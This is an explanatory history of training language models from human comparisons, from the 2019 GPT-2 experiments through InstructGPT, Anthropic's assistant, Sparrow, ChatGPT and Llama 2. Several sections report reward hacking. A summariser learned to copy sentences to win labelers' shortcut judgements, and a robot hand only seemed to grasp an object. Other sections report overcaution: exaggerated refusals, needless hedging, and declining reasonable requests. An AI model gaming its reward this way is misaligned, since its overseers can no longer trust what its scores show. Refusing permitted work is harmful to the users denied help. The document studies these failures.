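A choice between two options doesn't show how much better one is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it is also trained on pairs that include rewards in between. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, this limitation contributed to a policy that kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface, which is worth far more. Human inconsistency can help, because people make more mistakes on close pairs and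 the Bradley–Terry model assigns a small reward gap when votes are split. The synthetic judge never made mistakes, so its choices didn't provide this information.

Neither Christiano's team nor Ziegler's published figures on how consistent their ratings were. Kreutzer and colleagues published such figures for students judging translations, and found no clear advantage for comparisons. But the students judged a fixed set of translations, so their standards could not shift in response to an improving policy. The argument for comparisons is stronger when people judge the output of a policy that changes as they work.

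## The first language models trained on human comparisons, 2019 and 2020

Christiano's team had learned rewards from human comparisons of behavior in robot tasks and video games, and had trained its policies from scratch. In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, applied the idea to GPT-2, which could already write fluent English.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) trained models on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the third it summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and in the fourth it summarised posts from the discussion site Reddit. Each Reddit post came with its writer's own summary, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

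### From four samples to a reward

The team used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and for the story tasks they first trained it further on books. Then they followed three steps:

1. The model writes four outputs for each prompt, and a labeler picks the best. The company Scale AI supplied the labelers, who worked from a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 examples that the researchers had labeled.
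2. A copy of the language model becomes the reward model. A new final layer, which starts from random values, outputs a single number. The reward model trains on the labelers' choices in one pass, because more passes would overfit so few examples.
3. PPO trains the policy for two million episodes. In each episode, the policy writes one output for one prompt and receives the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

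The researchers tried using one network as both policy and reward model, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. This didn't work because they had at most 60,000 comparisons for training the reward model, but two million episodes for training the policy. The reward model would have had to train on the same comparisons many times to keep up with the policy.

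They also kept a hand-written rule because labelers found whole sentences easier to judge. Any story continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed reward of −1. A similar rule made summaries end between 55 and 75 tokens.

### PPO's clipped update

Plain REINFORCE takes one step on each batch of samples and then needs a new batch. Taking several steps on the same batch would use the samples more fully, but they came from the policy before the first step, and repeated steps often change the policy disastrously. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made repeated steps safer by limiting how much each token can contribute to an update.

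For each token in the batch, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ<sub>*t*</sub> of its current probability to its probability under the policy that wrote it. It also estimates the token's advantage *A<sub>t</sub>*, which is how much better things went than expected. It then maximises:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\right]$$

The constant ε is usually 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.5, and the token's advantage is 1. The objective rises as the token becomes more likely, until its probability reaches 0.6 and the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the token no longer affects the update. If the advantage is −1, the token stops affecting the update once its probability falls to 0.4.

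Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. Steps that improve other tokens might push our good token's probability down to 0.3, a ratio of 0.6. The clipped term is then 0.8 and the unclipped term is 0.6. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so the next step can raise the probability again.

On the first step on each batch, every ratio is 1 and the update is the same as REINFORCE with a baseline, so the clip has an effect only from the second step on. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps on each batch of 1,024 story continuations or 512 summaries, or about 7,800 updates in total for a story model and 15,600 for a summariser. The clip applies only to changes made within a batch, so the policy can still move a long way over thousands of batches. The KL penalty is still needed to keep it near the original model.

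The advantage comes from a second network, the value function, which predicts the final reward from the text so far. Suppose it predicts 0.2 before the first token of a three-token reply, 0.5 before the second and 0.1 before the third, and the reply then earns 0.6. The expected reward changed by 0.3, −0.4 and 0.5 as the policy wrote the three tokens. PPO adds to each change a discounted sum of the later ones:

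$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 0, the second token's advantage is −0.4, which depends entirely on the value function's predictions. With λ = 1, it is 0.1, the final reward minus the prediction before that token. This doesn't depend on the later predictions, but the token gets credit or blame for everything that came after it. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which gives 0.075.

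Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks. On each task, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 1 is the best result.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clip, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clip, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |

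The negative score comes from a single task, on which training without a limit did far worse than random. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, finished ahead in 28. PPO was attractive mainly because it achieved good results with a few lines of extra code. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, enforced a strict limit on each update but needed much more complex mathematics. Researchers still define new methods by how they differ from PPO's clip, as the title of *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests.

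### Happy and vivid stories

For the story tasks, the researchers generated continuations for 1,024 book excerpts and had three labelers judge each set. With 5,000 comparisons, the trained model beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for description. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference, as the resulting model beat the first model only 52% and 53% of the time.

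They also trained a model on the automatic sentiment score from their test of the KL penalty. A classifier of Amazon reviews produced this score. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to this one in 77% of cases. A happy passage in a novel is not much like a favourable product review, and the people making the comparisons could judge the passage itself.

### Summarisers that copied

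Summaries took 60,000 comparisons. The table shows how often labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries to the alternatives.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation first, then 60,000 comparisons | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
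| The same method with 30,000 comparisons | 40% | 62% |

Two of these results look wrong. The model beat human writers by a huge margin, and then lost to a program that copies the first three sentences. (It also lost on Reddit posts to a model trained on half as many comparisons, which probably reflects chance differences between training runs.)

The explanation is that the model had learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) lists how many sentences in the summaries were new, and the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy:

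| Training | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Comparisons | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Both | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28.3% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this doesn't prove that the reward model could distinguish important sentences from unimportant ones.

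### The labelers' shortcut

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the researchers had told labelers to reject invented information but had not told them to reject copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and those summaries were usually true, so training reinforced copying. On this account, the labelers followed their instructions, and a model that copies is at least better than one that makes things up.

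Labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, by 97% to 3% on Reddit and 89% to 11% on news. Accuracy doesn't explain this preference, because the researchers read the human summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the main point. They concluded that many labelers were working quickly by following a rule, which OpenAI put as "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true.

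The reward model learned this rule from the labelers' choices, and the policy learned to satisfy it. The evaluation could not reveal the problem because it used the same workforce and instructions, which is why Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". Two years earlier, the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object had exposed a similar weakness, but its judges could not see the truth, whereas the labelers could have found it with more effort.

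The researchers also attributed disagreement between labelers to the question they were asked. A labeler choosing between a summary with a factual error and one that misses the point has to decide which fault is worse, and honest people will decide differently. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has found a real one.

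### Continuous and batched labeling

The summarisation runs collected labels throughout training. As the policy changed, the system sent the policy's new outputs to labelers, got most answers back in about 30 minutes, and retrained the reward model 19 times over a run. This addressed a problem seen earlier in *Pong*, where a reward model that was not trained on the policy's later behaviour steered the policy toward the wrong behaviour. Labelers preferred the summaries from continuous collection on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, compared with a run whose 60,000 labels were all for outputs from the original GPT-2. Continuous collection made no difference on the story tasks.

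Continuous labeling meant that a fault in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and researchers could not easily test one part alone. It also weakened the checks on labelers, because by the time Scale identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers had already been used to train the reward model. The team thought that poor data was the main limit on the quality of their summaries, and that continuous labeling had made the data worse.

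They recommended working in batches instead. Researchers would collect labels for one policy, train a reward model on them, and keep that model frozen while training the next policy. They would then collect labels for the new policy. A batch can take days, which leaves time to check the work. Li, Miller and colleagues had reached much the same view in 2016 with their question-answering program.

After a reversed sign ruined a model during an overnight run, Ziegler and colleagues also proposed letting labelers halt the training if they saw something badly wrong, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line with the Andon cord.

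### A reward from existing ratings

In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, learned a reward for news summaries from crowd workers' existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles. Of the summaries that counted as good by the ROUGE-1 metric, people had rated only 39% as good.

The researchers paired the summaries of each article and fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. They also trained the same network to predict the human ratings directly. The version trained on pairs correlated slightly better with human ratings (0.505 against 0.487), and both correlated much better than ROUGE-1 (0.290). Both versions learned from the same human ratings, so the small advantage came from the loss, not from more reliable labels.

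They then trained one summariser on the learned reward and another on ROUGE-L. Three readers rated both summaries of 20 articles, and the summariser trained on the learned reward scored higher on 75% of the articles and lower on 15%. The test is small, but it compares the two rewards within the same system. Reinforcement learning trained only the part of that system that chose which sentences to use, and a separate network rephrased them, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had used it to train the whole text generator.

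### Better labels for Reddit summaries

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the GPT-2 experiments, tried Reddit summaries again. They switched to collecting labels in batches and trained four generations of reward model, each on all the comparisons labeled so far (roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000).

The researchers also supervised the labeling much more closely. New labelers practiced on shared examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held occasional video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which presumably made shortcuts less tempting.

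The labeling task also changed. Labelers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then compared two summaries instead of four and marked on a nine-point scale which was better and how confident they were. Labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

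The models were larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters in the style of GPT-3. Their training began with supervised fine-tuning on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. The value function, which had shared a network with the policy in 2019, became a separate network that started as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that separate networks earned clearly higher rewards but used more memory. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better labels and how much from better models.

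The results were much stronger. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were longer than the users', which labelers liked, but labelers still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length. They gave this model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the users' summaries.

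This time the model didn't succeed by copying. The team measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also occurred in the post in the same order. That share was 46% for the larger trained model and 49% for the supervised model of the same size.

Tests of the reward model also suggest that it had learned more than a simple rule. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Some scores were still odd. It scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in about 42% of cases. Around two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and many asked for advice. The smaller reward model had apparently learned to favor requests for advice whether or not the post made one. When researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers wanted no advice, it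 scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger model.

ROUGE matched labelers' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on comparisons, no better than chance. The reward model matched their preferences on 62% of those pairs, although training too hard against it eventually made summaries worse.

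PPO may have contributed less than the reward model. The team also tried sampling many summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest, which requires no reinforcement learning. Labelers judged these summaries about as good as PPO's when the two sets had the same average score. But with this method, a user has to wait while the model generates dozens or hundreds of summaries to get one.

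The comparison with supervised training favored the models trained on human feedback. The supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users, while the others also benefited from thousands of hours of paid judgment by the same group of labelers who later evaluated the results. A fair test would have spent the same money on carefully written summaries, but the researchers thought this too expensive. Their experiment shows that human comparisons can improve a model beyond the examples it began with, but not that paying for comparisons is a better use of money than paying for well-written examples.

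### From Reddit to the news

The researchers then gave the Reddit models news articles without any further training. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, imitation and comparisons on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
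| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| Google's T5, trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model whose human feedback covered only summaries of Reddit posts did almost as well at summarizing news articles as a model trained on news summaries, though its summaries were only a little over half as long. The feedback had evidently taught it something about summarizing in general.

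Labelers again preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary, even though these labelers were well trained. This time the researchers examined 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences, and mostly agreed with them. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites and weren't written to stand alone.

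Therefore, the 2019 labelers' apparent shortcut of favoring copied sentences was probably, for news articles, partly a sensible preference for accurate sentences over flawed reference summaries. The evidence that they took a shortcut is stronger for Reddit posts, where copied sentences did poorly once labelers had proper training.

### Why comparisons displaced users' reactions

Neither OpenAI team tested comparisons against implicit signals, and no single experiment showed why comparisons prevailed. The reasons are therefore inferred from separate projects, which also used different models and tasks.

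A pretrained model needs few labels. Earlier work had found that a model trained only to predict text could learn to recognise sentiment from very few labeled examples, and Ziegler and colleagues thought this might explain why the story tasks needed so little data. GPT-2 had presumably learned the difference between cheerful and gloomy prose before anyone labeled anything, so it only had to learn from the comparisons which one people wanted. The chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained at MIT on users' reactions produced much weaker text than GPT-2, which may account for some of their poor ratings.

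A reward model also lets a small number of labels guide much more training. In the story experiments, 5,000 comparisons guided two million episodes, or 400 per comparison. This weakens the MIT group's argument that explicit feedback can't scale. But it does not by itself favour explicit labels, because researchers can fit a reward model to implicit signals too.

On this reading, the most important reason is that the researcher chooses the question that paid labelers answer. A laugh or a long conversation may mean that a chatbot was helpful, or only that it was absurd. Stiennon and colleagues cited YouTube recommendations that promoted click-bait as an example of what happens when a system optimizes a simple measure that only roughly matches what its designers want. When labelers' answers turn out to reward the wrong thing, as they did in 2019, the researcher can rewrite the instructions and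 retrain the labelers, which isn't possible with shoppers or people chatting on a website.

The 2020 project was expensive, requiring a large paid workforce and about 320 GPU-days to train the larger policy by reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues expected the expense to be worthwhile mainly for tasks where people can recognise a good answer but good examples are slow or difficult to write.

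## From following instructions to chat products, 2021 to 2023

The summarisation models of 2020 did a single task. OpenAI had meanwhile begun selling access to GPT-3, and its customers wanted stories, lists of ideas, rewritten emails and answers to questions. Ouyang and colleagues used the summarisation team's method to train models to handle all of these requests. OpenAI released the resulting InstructGPT models to customers in January 2022 and published the paper in March. It released ChatGPT in November, and in July 2023 Meta described in detail how it had trained a chat model of the same kind.

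### The three stages of InstructGPT

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. Labelers wrote the prompts for the first version because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3. About 46% of customers' requests were for new text, such as a story. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the tasks that academic benchmarks mostly test.

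Training had three stages:

1. Labelers wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them for 16 passes. After the first pass the model got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, but further passes still raised labelers' ratings of its output.
2. Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained a fine-tuned GPT-3 against the reward model for 256,000 episodes, with a KL penalty whose coefficient β was 0.02.

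| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT dataset was less varied than its size suggests. Labelers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into many prompts by including different examples in each.

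Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. If a labeler ranks four outputs A, B, C and D in that order, the ranking implies six choices: A over B, C and D, B over C and D, and C over D. Ranking *K* outputs gives *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs give 36. But these pairs overlap, since each of the nine outputs appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same text repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass over the data. They therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses. This also saved a lot of computation, because the model scored each output only once.

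The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the rankings slightly better, but its training was less stable. PPO would also have needed much more compute, because the value function starts as a copy of the reward model.

### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

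Customers had written the prompts for a model that follows instructions, which gave InstructGPT an advantage. But the results were about the same on prompts they had written for GPT-3. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic benchmarks rephrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The collections were many times larger than OpenAI's set of written answers, but they contained little of the open-ended writing that customers mostly asked for.

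InstructGPT still hedged unnecessarily at times. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that it had learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. It also accepted false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. However, it could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in French, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data.

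### Truthfulness and toxicity

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. The gain depended on the prompt and the size of the model, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks such as summarisation, where everything in the output should come from the input, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

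The toxicity results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful reply, but there was no difference without that request. InstructGPT was considerably more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language. It did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

This is to be expected of a model that has learned to do as users ask. During training, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truth and harmlessness first. They left refusals to later work, partly because whether a reply does harm depends on where a customer uses it, and partly because a model trained to refuse may start refusing innocent requests.

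### The loss on benchmarks

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and DROP also requires some counting or arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

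| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried about it because a developer who loses abilities by making a model better behaved has a reason not to do so. Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during PPO. If *z* is a passage from the pretraining data, the full objective is:

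$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first term is the reward with its KL penalty. The second is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for predicting the passage well. The coefficient γ was 27.8, and the team used eight pretraining passages for each episode of reinforcement learning. All the InstructGPT results above come from models trained this way. The extra term recovered most of the lost performance on SQuAD and translation and hardly affected labelers' preferences. It did little for DROP, where the SFT model had also lost most of its ability, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

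A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, did not undo the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because PPO computes the penalty only on replies to customers' prompts, so the penalty does not directly preserve the model's behavior on other kinds of text.

All of this took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. SFT took 4.9, and PPO with pretraining text took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining total. The models were tested on customers' requests, so the results meant that a company could gain more from a little human feedback than from making its model a hundred times larger.

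### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers, published its own version. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) addressed the question of harm that OpenAI had postponed.

Anthropic had crowd workers hold open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn the workers chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful"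 meant. It collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Anthropic started with a model it had trained to behave as though a prompt with sample conversations always came first. It did not have people write example answers. It then used PPO to train the model against a reward model fitted to the comparisons. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might have been unnecessary.

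The aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on data for one aim did much worse than chance at picking the reply that was better on the other. Reward models trained on both kinds of data could learn both aims, and larger ones did so more easily. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the harmlessness data by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest.

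The policy had more trouble. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. Refusing is easy to learn and earns a good harmlessness score. Because workers had always picked the worse reply in the harmlessness conversations, those conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained few examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request. The team wanted a model, nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the person out of the plan. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have workers choose the better reply in both helpfulness and harmlessness conversations. Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional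 AI* (2022), used human comparisons for helpfulness only.

For about five weeks, Anthropic also retrained its models roughly once a week. Crowd workers compared replies from each new policy, and the team added their choices to the existing data and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the whole collection. The team wanted comparisons between good replies because a trained policy produces good replies, and a reward model trained mostly on mediocre ones cannot rank them reliably. Ziegler and colleagues had found continuous labeling helpful but hard to manage. A weekly cycle keeps much of the benefit without pausing the training run to collect labels.

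To check that the gain did not come simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about the same number of helpfulness comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several samples, and 15,000 comparisons of replies from the weekly policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. They also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warned against reading much into this. Workers did little fact-checking and often favoured replies with web links that did not work.

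On benchmarks, Anthropic's result looks like the opposite of OpenAI's. RLHF lowered the scores of small models, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after it when the prompt had no worked examples and equally well when it did. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF did essentially no harm to large models' performance. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, since Bai and colleagues did not report results on reading passages or translation, where OpenAI's scores fell most. But both groups used HellaSwag, on which PPO alone lowered GPT-3's score and RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models. The two projects differed in their starting models, data and question formats, and whether RLHF lowers scores seems to depend on such differences.

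### WebGPT, LaMDA and Sparrow

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then wrote an answer supported by its quotations. The quotations let labelers judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. The model learned to use the browser from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers, using roughly 16,000 to train a reward model and the rest for evaluation. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped less than this selection, and combining the two gave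 no significant improvement over selection alone.

Google's *LaMDA* (2022) was a conversational model that learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) describes the labels, which covered whether a reply was sensible, specific, interesting, safe and supported by outside sources. Bai and colleagues point out that these ratings were absolute, not comparative, and that Google used only supervised training. The model learned both to write replies and to predict their ratings, so the system could discard candidates it predicted to be unsafe and choose among the rest. This avoids the instability of reinforcement learning, but the system has to generate several candidates for every reply.

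*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's Sparrow, whose reward combined people's preferences between replies with their judgments of whether a reply broke a particular rule. Anthropic had asked workers for a general impression of harm, whereas DeepMind divided good behaviour into separate rules. Asking about one rule at a time spares people from weighing one fault against another, which the labelers of Ziegler and colleagues had disagreed about how to do. Sparrow could also search Google and show users the results as evidence.

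### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI published no research paper on the training of ChatGPT. In its launch announcement in November 2022, the company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. It started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. For SFT, human AI trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. For the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked some of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

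The announcement listed ChatGPT's training stages but, unlike the InstructGPT paper, did not give the number of conversations or rankings, the size of the policy or reward model, or the strength of the KL penalty. It also did not say whether OpenAI kept the pretraining term, or how the company handled the conflict between helpfulness and refusal that had troubled Anthropic. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from RLHF and how much from a better pretrained model, the conversations written for training, or a free and convenient chat page.

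### Llama 2

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) criticized the fine-tuning of commercial chat models as "often not transparent or easily reproducible". They described in detail how Meta had trained chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Meta released most of these models for anyone to download.

The team began with millions of public SFT examples, but set them aside because a smaller number of carefully written ones worked better, and stopped collecting at 27,540. When the researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's, the model's were often as good, so they moved the annotators' effort from writing answers to comparing them.

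Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. They produced 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's two public datasets. Meta used the strength of each preference to fix a weakness of plain comparisons, which do not show how far apart two replies are. It subtracted a margin *m* inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

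$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l) - m)}}$$

The margin is larger when the annotator found one reply much better. If the chosen reply scores 0.8 higher than the other, the loss is 0.37 without a margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the two scores further apart.

Meta dealt with the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each. PPO used the safety score if the team had marked the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. Both reward models started from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge. Without that knowledge, a reward model might favour an invented fact because it lacked the information to identify it as false.

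The helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 63% of new helpfulness comparisons, which seems low given that guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 81% where annotators had found one reply significantly better and 55% where they could hardly choose. GPT-4 scored 59% overall when simply asked to choose between the same replies.

The team received new comparisons every week and trained five successive versions with RLHF. For the first four, it didn't use PPO. Instead, the largest model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the team fine-tuned on the selected answers as it would on human-written ones. It also trained the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers. At first, the team trained each version only on samples from the previous one, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples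 from all earlier versions solved the problem. In the last round, the team applied PPO after this fine-tuning. PPO ran for 200 to 400 updates, which took about five and a half minutes each for the largest model, or 18 to 37 hours in total.

In long conversations, early versions of the model stopped following instructions such as "play a character" or "answer briefly" after a few turns. The researchers attached the instruction to every user message, collected the model's replies, and then trained the model on the same conversations with the instruction kept only in the first message. The model then followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

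RLHF also changed how varied the answers were. The researchers sampled 25 replies to each of 20 prompts at different temperatures. Higher temperatures spread probability more evenly over the possible tokens. Later versions of the model gave nearly the same reply to factual questions even at high temperatures, but still wrote varied poems. Loss of variety, a common complaint about reward training, occurred here mainly on questions with one right answer.

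The chat model overtook ChatGPT in the third round, according to Meta's own reward models. With GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, the final version won over 60% of comparisons. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, which included no coding or reasoning, human judges preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of cases, ChatGPT in about 32%, and neither in the rest. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their safety training sometimes made the model decline reasonable requests, a problem Anthropic's early policies also had.

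### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Many of the Llama 2 researchers had expected to rely on written examples, but changed their minds during the project. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they object that SFT teaches a model to imitate careless examples as well as good ones, and they add that it cannot take a model beyond the best annotators. People can judge writing they could not have written themselves, just as they can judge a painting without being able to paint. As evidence, they show that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions, though their own reward model did the scoring.

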